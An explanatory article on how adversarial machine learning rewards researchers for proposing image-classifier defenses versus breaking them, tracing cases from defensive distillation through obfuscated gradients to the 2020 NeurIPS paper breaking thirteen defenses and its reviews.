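# Publication and career incentives in adversarial machine learning: proposing new defenses versus breaking existing ones

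## What it means to break a defense, and how researchers earn credit

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately manipulate a machine learning model's inputs or training data to make the model fail, and how to prevent such failures. A defense is a method for keeping the model's behavior correct under such manipulation. Researchers have published many defenses since the mid-2010s, but most have not lasted. In early 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, cited seventeen papers to support its claim that most proposed defenses are soon shown to have been tested incorrectly or incompletely.

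One explanation is how the field rewards researchers. Proposing a defense gives a researcher something new to publish, while showing that someone else's defense fails may seem to add nothing. According to this argument, the field therefore gets many defenses and few serious tests of them. Other researchers hold almost the opposite view, that attacks get the attention and defenses get too little. To judge between these views, readers need to know what it takes to break a defense and what a researcher gets for doing it.

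### A worked case on handwritten digits

The simplest setting is MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) labels each picture as a digit from 0 to 9. Each pixel is a number between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong. The alteration must be limited, because otherwise an attacker could paint a 1 over a 7 and the model would be right to answer "1". Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, usually written ε, which is the most the attacker may change the input. A common measure is the max-norm, the largest change to any single pixel. Under this measure, if x is a picture with true label y and f is the classifier, an altered picture x′ is an adversarial example when |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i and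 f(x′) ≠ y.

The usual budget on MNIST lets an attacker change each pixel by at most 0.3. A black pixel may become as bright as 0.3 and a white one as dark as 0.7, so a 7 still looks like a slightly dirty 7. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, gave an example that brightens some pixels and darkens others within this budget. The changes look like random noise, but he chose them so that a simple classifier would mistake the 7 for a 0.

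An attacker who has the model can find such patterns by computing the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether brightening it slightly would push the model towards a mistake or away from one. The attack changes every pixel slightly in the direction that pushes the model towards a mistake, pulls back any pixel whose total change exceeds the budget, and repeats, often hundreds of times.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Suppose a classifier gets 980 of 1,000 unaltered test pictures right. If the best available attack spoils 30 of those, robust accuracy is 95%. If somebody then finds an attack that spoils 900, robust accuracy falls to 8%, although the model hasn't changed. Finding the true worst case would require checking every permitted alteration, which is usually intractable. Some researchers instead prove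 a guaranteed minimum, but as of 2019 they could mostly do so only for networks built with the proof in mind. Other researchers attack the model and report the accuracy that remains, which can overstate the worst-case accuracy but can't understate it.

Weak attacks are particularly misleading against defenses with obfuscated gradients. Such a defense hides the signal that attack algorithms follow, so weak attacks fail and the model looks robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defense that was designed to do this. It replaces a standard component of the network with one that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image then alters which values are kept, and the output changes so abruptly that the gradient is no longer a useful guide. The usual search therefore fails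 to find adversarial examples that still exist.

Researchers should test a defense with an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defense by someone who knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues explain that existing attacks are not enough, because their inventors tuned them against earlier defenses. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system. The defender may therefore rely only on small, replaceable secrets, such as random numbers drawn fresh for each input.

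All of this takes work at a budget of 0.3 but none at 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, which is 0.5. A budget of 0.5 therefore lets an attacker replace every picture with a solid mid-grey square. The classifier then sees the same input whatever the original digit was, so its answer is right for only one of the ten digits. If the digits are equally common, it scores 10%, the same as random guessing would on average.

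So no defense for a ten-class problem can exceed about 10% robust accuracy at this budget, whatever its design or training. A higher figure, such as the more than 60% reported for the defense published in 2024, can only come from a mistake in the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues had already published this argument in their 2019 guide as a sanity check for authors and reviewers.

The budget is part of the threat model, the stated limits on what the attacker knows and may change. The threat model also determines what counts as a break. If defenders claim robustness up to a budget of 0.3 and an attacker succeeds only at 0.35, the attacker has learned something useful about the defense but has not broken it. Carlini and colleagues insist on this rule, which protects defenders from attackers who exceed the stated limits. Within those limits, a defender has to show that no permitted alteration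 works, while an attacker only needs to produce alterations that do, which anyone can verify by running the model.

### Three kinds of paper

This research produces three kinds of paper. A defense paper mainly contributes a new defense. A breaking paper mainly shows that one or more published defenses fail under the conditions their authors claimed they would withstand. A new-attack paper introduces a new attack and usually demonstrates it on systems with no defense.

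In a clear example of a breaking paper, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, each within its own threat model, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. They used tools that other researchers already knew well, and concluded that the problem with the original evaluations was their method, not a lack of technology. The paper offers no new algorithm, but its finding that thirteen published claims were too strong is new.

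The distinction is not always sharp, because earlier breaking papers often had to introduce new techniques to get past a defense and could claim credit for both the technique and the break. A paper's main result usually determines how to classify it. The distinction matters because the two sides of the dispute often count different things.

The argument that attacks are rewarded more than defenses rests partly on counts of published papers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified papers cited in sixteen systematic reviews of AI security and found 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attacks for each defense. He counted a paper as an attack if its main contribution was to identify, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a vulnerability, which includes both new ways to extract private training data and demonstrations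 that a published defense does not work. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues made a narrower count of preprints and found about one paper that re-evaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed a defense.

The two ratios point in opposite directions, but both may be right. They cover different years and topics, and Carlini and colleagues give their figure in a footnote without saying how they counted, so the difference between the ratios is not meaningful. A field could easily reward new attacks well while giving little credit for breaking existing defenses. Evidence that attack papers do well would then not refute the complaint about breaking papers, and evidence that breaking papers do badly would not show that defenses are over-rewarded relative to new attacks.

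### How credit works

Researchers in machine learning and computer security, unlike those in most sciences, earn credit mainly by publishing papers at selective annual conferences. The general machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Machine learning also has a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). Security researchers submit to IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. Volunteer reviewers score each submission, and a more senior researcher weighs their reports.

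The first reward for a paper is acceptance, followed by citations and sometimes an award or a prominent talk. Universities, companies and funders commonly consider all of these when they hire, promote or fund researchers, and two or three accepted papers can decide a doctoral student's next job.

The timing of these rewards favors defenders in one respect. Reviewers accept a defense based on its authors' own tests. If someone breaks it a year later, the authors normally keep the publication, while the person who broke it still has to get their own paper accepted. But Zhang thinks defenders are also at a disadvantage, because reviewers have reason to doubt from the start a defense that a later attack can overturn, whereas a newly found vulnerability still counts as a discovery even after someone fixes it.

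Conference organizers see credit as a way to influence what researchers work on. In *MLRC 2026*, a NeurIPS post about a long-running challenge in which researchers repeat published experiments (now an official track of the conference), the organizers wrote that such studies are "not easily rewarded by the ML community's standard metric of novelty", and that to get serious work they had to build a path to publication and recognition. A breaking paper resembles a reproducibility study because both return to somebody else's result, but the person who breaks a defense also has to devise a test that the original authors did not run. The remark is therefore good evidence about the field's incentives in general but only indirect evidence about breaking papers.

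### What reviewers look for in 2026

Reviewers judge novelty on the review form, usually under the name of originality. ICML reviewers rate originality, soundness, presentation and significance from 1 to 4 each. In 2026, both ICML and NeurIPS tell reviewers that "originality does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method" and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. ICLR asks reviewers whether a paper will "contribute new knowledge" and does not require it to beat the best previous results. Read literally, these rules allow credit for a paper that breaks a defense using only familiar tools.

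Other passages in the conference guidelines leave less room for papers that break defenses. ICML gives "well-known results" as an example of grounds for a strong reject, its lowest recommendation. NeurIPS has a separate category for negative results. It sets a high bar on originality there, and the finding must "run counter to a popularly held understanding". Because defenses in this field usually break, a reviewer can say that a new break surprises nobody, even if the result is correct, carefully argued and important to everyone who uses the defense. Authors can avoid this problem at NeurIPS by submitting under the general category, where the more relaxed wording applies, but they must choose before they submit and cannot switch later.

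Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, by contrast, reviewers judge only whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in its findings. Reviewers who are unsure about interest should assume that it exists. The editors deliberately avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and state that "novelty of the studied method is not a necessary criterion for acceptance". In TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, they invite reproducibility studies and promise to accept sound papers of modest significance, but they reject papers that only repeat a published reproduction or that rerun an experiment without drawing a wider lesson. A competent break of one defense that nobody had re-examined before should meet both criteria.

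TMLR still confers prestige, but at a later stage. Reviewers first answer yes or no to the two questions, and only then say whether an accepted paper deserves a certification. The highest certification, which the editors equate with a best paper award at a top conference, goes to work of broad significance. A separate one exists for reproductions that add substantial analysis. Judging by the review forms, an author who breaks a defense therefore has a fairer chance of publication at TMLR than at the conferences, but can be less sure of the honors that impress a hiring committee.

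Written criteria show what organizers want from reviewers, but tired volunteers do not always follow them. These are also the 2026 rules, while much of the dispute concerns papers reviewed between 2016 and 2021.

### Four claims to test

The criticism that the field rewards proposing defenses over breaking them consists of four claims, any of which could be true without the others: reviewers press authors for novelty, papers that break defenses are harder to publish, other researchers cite those papers less, and few people write them.

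The best evidence of novelty pressure would be reviewers accepting that a break is correct but marking the paper down for lacking a new technique. Accepted papers that use only known tools would be evidence against it, particularly if reviewers praised their findings. The pressure, if it exists, does not necessarily favor defenses. Zhang argues that novelty is easier for attackers, because every newly released model is a new target and one new way for it to fail can be enough for a paper. That seems right for papers on new attacks, but it doesn't much help a researcher who uses a ten-year-old method against a two-year-old defense.

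To find out whether breaking papers are harder to publish, one would ideally compare the share of them that a conference accepts with the share of defense papers of similar quality. A list of celebrated breaking papers proves little, since readers rarely see the rejected ones. ICML, for example, publishes the reviews of rejected papers only when the authors agree. Even equal acceptance rates would not quite answer the question. If only very skilled people attempt a break, their papers should do better than average, and researchers who expect a rejection may never write the paper.

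Citations are easy to count but hard to interpret. The natural test is to compare a breaking paper's citations with those of the defenses it breaks, over the same years. If the defenses keep collecting more citations after the break, that supports the claim that proposing defenses earns more credit than breaking them; if the breaking paper overtakes them, that weakens the claim. But a paper that breaks thirteen defenses can draw readers from all thirteen, so its citation count is a poor guide to how often a paper that breaks one will be cited. Citations to a defense also don't always reflect credit, since some may be warnings that it failed.

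One can test whether few people write breaking papers by counting the authors and checking how many names recur. The 2019 estimate of one re-evaluation for every ten defenses is a starting point, although it counts papers rather than people. It is harder to show that poor rewards keep the group small, because people may stay out for other reasons. The work can be slow, for example. According to Carlini and colleagues, the researchers who examined the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing their security. If newcomers arrived once conferences offered more credit for breaks, that would suggest that poor rewards had kept them out. Otherwise, the effort or skill required, or dislike of the work, would be likelier explanations.

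## 2014 to 2018: the first broken defenses and the awards for breaking them

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that small changes to an image could make a neural network mislabel it. They also suggested the first defense, adversarial training, in which the developer generates these altered images, called adversarial examples, during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. This took too much computation to be practical until 2014, when Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method. It makes an adversarial example in one step, by using the gradient to find which direction to shift each pixel to increase the model's error, then shifting every pixel by the maximum amount allowed.

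In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot compared the early defenses to a game of whack-a-mole. A model trained on adversarial examples made in one step usually resisted new examples of the same kind, but an attack that took many small steps could usually fool it. In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* cited four other early defenses that had failed or helped only slightly.

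### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published at IEEE S&P in 2016, was the defense that raised the most hope. A classifier gives each class a raw score, and a final step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To apply the defense, a developer trains a network in which the softmax first divides every score by a constant T, called the temperature. This makes the probabilities less extreme, so the network might call a digit 80% likely to be a 7 and 20% likely to be a 1. The developer then trains a second network at the same temperature, using these probabilities as labels, and sets T back to 1 when the network goes into use. Papernot and colleagues reported that this cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

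*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, July 2016) explained why the attacks had failed. During training, the second network makes its scores about T times larger to compensate for the division by T. On MNIST with T set to 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the average size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. Once the temperature returns to 1, scores this large saturate the softmax. Scores of 5 and 3, for example, give two classes probabilities of about 88% and 12%. With scores of 500 and 300, the first class gets practically 100%, and a small change to the picture makes no visible difference. The gradient of the probabilities is therefore almost zero, so attacks that use it fail. Attacks that use the raw scores fail because they give weight to large score changes that don't affect the answer.

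Carlini and Wagner fixed this by dividing the scores by T before computing the gradient. With this and two other minor changes to a standard attack, they made the network give a wrong answer of their choosing on 96.4% of the digits, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network. They had tuned it for distilled networks, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it is no evidence that distillation helped.

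That same month Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defense also withstood the fast gradient sign method, but this was another existing attack that had not been adapted to the defense.

Carlini and Wagner's second paper, in August, was more ambitious. They treated the search for an adversarial example as a single minimization problem:

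minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term keeps the altered picture x′ close to the original x. The second measures how far the attacker is from the goal. It is the highest raw score among the other classes minus the score of the target class, and it stops falling once the target class leads by a chosen margin. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attacker finds a good value by trial. Because ℓ uses the raw scores, the saturated softmax no longer hides the gradient.

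Carlini and Wagner built three versions of the attack, each for a different way of measuring the size of a change, and all three succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks. They also showed that an attacker didn't need to attack the distilled network directly, because an image altered until an ordinary network was confidently wrong about it often fooled the distilled network too. They recommended that anyone proposing a defense at least test it against their attacks.

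Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, recalls that he and Wagner thought their attack too simple to be impressive and planned to send the paper to a workshop. When the workshop postponed its deadline, they submitted to Euro S&P, the European counterpart of IEEE S&P, which rejected it. According to Carlini, a few reviewers were happy with the paper, but others complained of "limited novelty" and "no real insights", and one wrote a single sentence telling them to try a machine learning venue. This account relies on Carlini's memory of his own rejection, and he had not kept the first round of reviews.

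IEEE S&P then accepted the paper for its May 2017 meeting and gave it an award (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2017). An attendee's account, Nebelwelt's *Oakland'17, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy* (2017), and Carlini's *List of Publications* both identify the award as best student paper. The judges considered all 60 accepted papers, according to Georgia Tech (2017). The defensive distillation paper is not on IEEE's list of 2016 awards, so in this case the paper that broke the defense won an award that the paper proposing it did not.

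Distillation remained in the literature for a while. Papernot and colleagues extended the method to deal with its numerical problems. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) still presented it as an improvement in resilience, and noted that Carlini and Wagner's attacks "are claimed to be successful" against it.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 many defenders had given up on classifying altered images correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took ten such detectors from seven recent papers and evaded all of them.

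They tested each detector against up to three kinds of attacker. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their authors had believed, even against the weakest attacker, who does not know that a detector exists. The strongest attacker knows everything about the detector. Against this attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image collections such as MNIST. A third attacker, who knows the type of detector but not its trained parameters, could often succeed by building a similar detector and attacking that.

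How well a detector by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues worked depended heavily on what the attacker knew. They had added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a network that recognizes the ten digits. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the original ten-class network and passed the resulting pictures to the new one, it flagged 98.5% of them. They then attacked the eleven-class network directly, trying to make it classify the pictures as ordinary digits. This worked every time, and the average size of the change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%.

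Another group had used a separate network as the detector, so an attacker had to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into one artificial classifier with eleven outputs, in which the eleventh was the largest exactly when the detector raised an alarm. They ran their usual attack on this classifier, and again it always succeeded. The hard part was choosing a formula that kept all the outputs on a similar scale, since otherwise the attack would put too much weight on fooling one network and too little on the other. They warn that the most obvious formula often makes a detector look far stronger than it is.

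The study appeared at AISec, an ACM workshop on artificial intelligence and security, and was a finalist for best paper according to Carlini's list. That year Carlini and Wagner posted a short note that defeated two more defenses. At a USENIX workshop, Carlini, Warren He and others showed that three defenses that combined weaker ones were not strong either. The list shows no prize for the note or the USENIX paper.

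### Obfuscated gradients at ICLR 2018

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes ICLR 2018 as "teeming with defense methods". In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine accepted papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. They posted their results in February, before the conference. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, under each paper's own threat model.

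One of the seven is a borderline case. Xingjun Ma and colleagues had proposed a statistical measure for detecting adversarial examples. They told Athalye's group that they had not meant it as a defense, but they had argued in their paper that it was hard to evade.

The defenses hid their gradients in three ways. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others were random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. The rest passed the image through a long chain of computations, in which the gradient shrinks towards zero or becomes extremely large.

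Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it, to try to remove small alterations. A pixel at 0.66 becomes 0.7. Suppose also that the classifier's score for the correct class rises by 5 for each unit of brightness in this pixel. If the attacker darkens the pixel to 0.655, it still rounds to 0.7 and the score doesn't change. The measured gradient is therefore zero, and an ordinary gradient-based attack stops.

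Athalye and colleagues restored the signal by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation, but only while computing the gradient:

1. The attacker runs the altered picture through the real defense, including the rounding, and sees what the defended model answers.
2. To decide which way to move each pixel, the attacker pretends that the defense used a smooth function with nearly the same output. For rounding, a function that leaves the pixel unchanged is close enough.
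3. The attacker then proceeds as in an ordinary attack, but usually for more steps, because each direction is only approximately right.

In the example, the approximation gives a gradient of 5, so the attacker learns that darkening the pixel will lower the score. Changing it from 0.66 to 0.64 makes the defense round it to 0.6, and the score falls by half a point. Over many pixels and steps, these losses add up to a wrong answer. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, the attacker replaces the gradient of f(g(x)), which is useless, with the gradient of f at the point g(x). The approximation is justified because g(x) is close to x.

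They call the technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation because it uses the approximation only in the backward pass, the stage that computes gradients. Keeping the real defense in the first stage is important because an attacker who replaces it is looking for the weaknesses of a slightly different model. When they used the approximation in both stages, their attack on one defense failed entirely and their attack on another became many times weaker.

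They also broke thermometer encoding this way. This defense, by Jacob Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the rising column in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The row stays the same until the pixel crosses the next tenth, so the gradient is again useless. Athalye and colleagues approximated each sudden jump with a ramp that rises steadily with brightness. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from the reported 50% to 0%.

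Buckman and colleagues had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy, which fell to 30% under a stronger attack. Adversarial training alone gave 47% at the same budget, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues think this happened because the combined model trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a strong one.

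Breaking randomized defenses required a different method. Cihang Xie and colleagues resized each image by a random amount and added a random border before classifying it. They tested this defense against attacks that used small fixed sets of these random choices, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new random choices at every step of their attack and followed the gradient averaged over them. This reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

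PixelDefend, by Yang Song and colleagues, is an example of a long chain of computation. It uses a model of what ordinary images look like to clean up each picture before classification. Song and colleagues had judged it too difficult to compute gradients through the whole cleaning process, but Athalye and colleagues avoided doing so by using a smooth approximation.

| Defense | Images | Robust accuracy reported by its authors | Robust accuracy found by Athalye and colleagues |
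|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and borders | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Every row uses a budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in a digital image. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and the 32.8% is based only on images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

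Athalye and colleagues partially broke Defense-GAN, which cleans pictures of digits by replacing each one with the nearest image a generator can produce. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect cleaning step would have left unchanged, but the actual step was imprecise enough to disturb them. A second attack, using the smooth approximation, succeeded on only 45% of images.

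Athalye and colleagues said in their ICML talk that most of the defense papers gave about half their space to testing, but the tests were flawed. Buckman and colleagues, for instance, found that adversarial examples copied from a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while their own attack, with full access to the model, reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with full access can also use the copied examples, so 80% was too high by their own results. Athalye and colleagues include this in a list of warning signs, along with a one-step attack beating a many-step attack and an attacker with an unlimited budget still failing on some images.

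Two defenses survived. Aleksander Madry and colleagues used adversarial training against a strong many-step attack and had checked for all the warning signs. The defense by Taesik Na and colleagues held up partly because they had claimed so little. They had tested it with a strong attack and reported about 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where Madry's method reaches more than 70%. ICLR accepted both papers, so honestly reporting a low figure did not prevent publication. But acceptance did little to separate sound claims from unsound ones. Ma and colleagues' paper, whose measure failed, received a talk, while Madry's received a poster.

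*Obfuscated Gradients* won one of two Best Paper Awards at ICML 2018, according to ICML's list of that year's awards. The conference accepted more than 600 papers, Synced reported in *ICML 2018 Announces Best Paper Awards* (2018).

### What the awarded papers had in common

Within fourteen months, two selective conferences, one in security and one in machine learning, gave awards to papers that broke defenses. If ICML had given its two awards to accepted papers at random, each paper would have had less than one chance in 300 of winning. Hardly any defense paper of the period received comparable recognition. These prizes are hard to reconcile with the claim that breaking defenses goes unrewarded.

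Both winners offered more than a break, however. Carlini's publication list gives the venue and any award for seven breaking papers that he co-wrote from 2016 to 2018, and they form a small, uneven test of what was rewarded:

| Breaking paper | Defenses attacked | Technique | Venue | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First break of defensive distillation, 2016 | 1 | Minor changes to a known attack | Preprint only | None |
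| *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* | 1 | Three new attacks | IEEE S&P 2017 | Best student paper |
| Note on MagNet and one other defense, 2017 | 2 | Gradients through the whole defended model | Preprint only | None |
| Combinations of weak defenses | 3 | Attacks adapted to each combination | USENIX workshop, 2017 | None |
| Ten detection methods | 10 | New attack objectives | AISec workshop, 2017 | Finalist, best paper |
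| *Obfuscated Gradients* | 9 examined, 7 broken at least partly | Three techniques for recovering gradients | ICML 2018 | Best paper |
| Two defenses from CVPR 2018 | 2 | Existing techniques | Workshop, 2018 | None |

Introducing a new technique seems more likely to have been the condition for a prize than breaking many defenses at once. All three papers that won or nearly won a prize introduced one. The winning paper at IEEE S&P dealt with only one defense, while the study of ten detectors was only a finalist at a workshop. The closest comparison is between the two papers on defensive distillation, which have the same authors and appeared within about a month of each other. The first was enough to show that the defense didn't work. The second, which won the prize, provided a general method that other researchers could use on any defense.

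In the same year that Anish Athalye and Carlini won an ICML award for breaking ICLR defenses, they reduced the accuracy of two defenses from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, to 0%. They used only existing techniques and published the result as a workshop note.

The comparison has serious limits. The papers without prizes were mostly short, and the authors may never have sent them to a major conference. By Carlini's account, he and Wagner had meant even the eventual IEEE S&P winner for a workshop. Most good papers don't win prizes, so the lack of one is weak evidence about any single paper. All seven papers share an author, so they aren't evidence of how reviewers would have treated an unknown student with the same result. In 2018, ICML also accepted at least one paper from outside Carlini's circle, by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, on the dangers of testing defenses with weak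 attacks.

It is also unclear what the judges meant to reward, because ICML's award page gives only titles and authors. *Obfuscated Gradients* combined new techniques with a striking result about a whole conference, and either could have impressed the committee. A better test of whether breaking defenses is enough to win an award would be a paper that broke many of them with familiar tools. Tramèr and colleagues published one at NeurIPS in 2020.

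Some prizes from these years went to attacks that broke no published defense. Carlini and Wagner won best paper at a 2018 workshop on deep learning and security for an attack that made a speech recognizer transcribe a nearly unchanged recording as any phrase they chose. A 2017 workshop on machine learning security gave its "best attack paper award" to BadNets, according to NYU's *Best attack paper award at NIPS ML'Sec17*. BadNets are neural networks that someone has trained to contain a hidden fault. These awards suggest that a good attack could win a prize whether or not it overturned someone's claim. If so, part of the credit that Carlini and Wagner received at IEEE S&P was for a new attack, which they demonstrated on distillation.

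Euro S&P reviewers had rejected essentially the same paper that later won, which already contained the three new attacks, and at least some of them found too little novelty in it. Carlini himself was reluctant to name the attack because he saw it as ordinary gradient descent. A new technique may therefore have been necessary for a prize, but readers disagreed about what counted as new.

### The example of cryptography

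Athalye and colleagues ended their ICML talk by quoting the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who warned that anyone can invent a cipher they can't break themselves. An inventor's failure to break their own cipher is therefore weak evidence that it is secure. Athalye and colleagues concluded that machine learning researchers should learn to break defenses before trying to build them, and they called for more papers that re-evaluate published defenses.

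In cryptography, breaking other people's ciphers is an established route to a reputation. Designers expect others to attack a new cipher, and someone who has broken several well-known ones has shown the judgment that makes their own designs worth reading. Failed attacks are also useful, because people trust a cipher more after it survives them. Similarly, in 2018 Athalye and colleagues reported that they could not break Madry's defense, adversarial training, and in their talk they challenged the audience to try. A researcher with only that failed attack to report would have had a harder time publishing it.

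The parallel with cryptography is imperfect. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that in cryptography the defender seems to have the advantage, given reasonable assumptions, whereas in machine learning it was far easier to fool a model than to build one that nobody could fool. A break of a respected cipher is therefore surprising, while by mid-2018 specialists mostly expected new image defenses to be broken.

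Cryptographers also seem to admire new methods most. When Carlini looked for attack papers that mattered far more than his own, he named those that introduced differential and linear cryptanalysis, two general methods for attacking ciphers. Cryptography appears to differ from adversarial machine learning in what more routine breaks can do for a newcomer. The awards of 2017 and 2018 provide no evidence on that point, because they went to papers that introduced new methods.

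## 2019 to 2021: reviewers ask what is new in a paper that breaks defenses

In February 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry posted a paper that broke thirteen defenses. It introduced no new attack technique, unlike the prize-winning papers of 2017 and 2018 that broke defenses, including the one by Athalye and colleagues that won a best paper award at ICML. NeurIPS accepted the 2020 paper without giving it a best paper award, and published the reviews.

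### Thirteen defenses and no new tools

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether defenders had learned from the failures at ICLR 2018. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably". The group estimated that the share of defense papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Only three of the thirteen papers they examined lacked one.

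They chose the thirteen defenses by two rules. Each had to have been accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, so independent reviewers had found it interesting and sound. Each also had to illustrate a distinct idea, so if the group expected two defenses to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported on every defense they had picked at the start. If they had attacked thirty and written up only the thirteen that failed, the result would have meant much less. The thirteen were not a random sample, however, so the result doesn't show what share of all accepted defenses would have failed.

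Most of the group's attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. An attack works by raising a number, the objective, that is supposed to measure how close the model is to a mistake. Often the defenders had chosen an objective that measured the wrong thing. In an invented example with three classes, one alteration leaves the model 34% sure of the correct class and 33% sure of each of the others, so it still answers correctly. Another leaves it 45% sure of the correct class and 55% sure of a wrong one, so it answers wrongly. An attack that only lowers the probability of the correct class will select the first alteration, however long it runs, while an attack that compares the correct class with its strongest rival will select the second.

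Several of the thirteen were detectors, which the group often evaded with a method from 2016. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of, say, a dog, and alters a picture of a cat until one of the network's inner layers responds to both in almost the same way. Any later part of the system that relies on that layer then treats the cat picture as an ordinary picture of a dog.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that earlier papers breaking defenses had shown only the attack that finally worked, without explaining how anyone found it or what had failed first. They suspected that this was partly why defenders kept reusing old adaptive attacks without changing them to suit the new defense. For each of the thirteen defenses they broke, they therefore described their first guesses on reading the paper, the experiments that followed, and the final attack. They also contacted every defense's authors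 before submitting. One group didn't answer the first message, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Carlini was more worried by how the defenses had failed than by how many had. Like the ICLR 2018 defenses, many of them made it hard for an attack to follow the gradient, although their authors argued at length that they had avoided this. He saw no "new deep lesson" in the failures. That seems accurate, but a reviewer looking for novelty could easily use it as a reason to reject the paper.

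### The NeurIPS reviews

All three reviewers of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues thought its claims and methods were correct, but disagreed about how valuable the result was.

Reviewer 3 had two main objections. The first was that the problem was already well known, since earlier papers had shown that defenses often fail against stronger attacks than their authors tried. The second was that existing techniques had broken the thirteen defenses, "hence the technical part is not novel". The reviewer praised the writing and the experiments, thought the list of recurring attack themes seemed new, and found some of the tricks interesting. The reviewer also suggested dropping some defenses from the main text to focus on those that involved a new idea.

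Reviewer 2, who claimed long experience in security research, called the result "sobering" but complained that the authors had not said precisely what the attacker knows and can do in each case. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer still wanted more rigor on this point, but considered the paper important because it "shows the low quality of adversarial ML defense publications that are accepted". Reviewer 1 valued the guidance for future defenders and asked whether the authors could turn their lessons into automated attacks.

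Tramèr and colleagues replied that using existing techniques was "a strength rather than a weakness". If they had invented new attacks, readers might have concluded that researchers still lacked the tools to test defenses properly. They also said their paper differed from the earlier ones Reviewer 3 had mentioned, which appeared when defenders had little motive to run strong adaptive attacks and few tools for doing so. By 2020 nearly all of the thirteen papers claimed to follow the recommended practice, so the failure of their defenses showed that the recommendations had not been enough.

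To Reviewer 2 they replied that all thirteen defenses assumed an attacker with full access to the model.

Reviewer 3 wrote afterwards that the reply had dealt with the concerns about related work, and did not mention technical novelty again. According to the meta-review, in which a senior researcher explains the decision, the original reviews of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues were mixed. After several rounds of discussion, the reviewers tended to agree that the paper "has its value although being not perfect", and NeurIPS accepted it.

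Reviewer 3 accepted that a break was correct and still counted its lack of new techniques as a weakness, which is direct evidence of novelty pressure. The pressure did not decide the outcome, and the meta-review also mentions concerns about the choice of defenses and the analysis of the experiments. The published reviews do not include scores, so it is unclear how much the objection counted against the paper. Reviewer 3 would have had less reason to object under NeurIPS's 2026 reviewer guidance, which treats new insight from evaluating existing methods as original.

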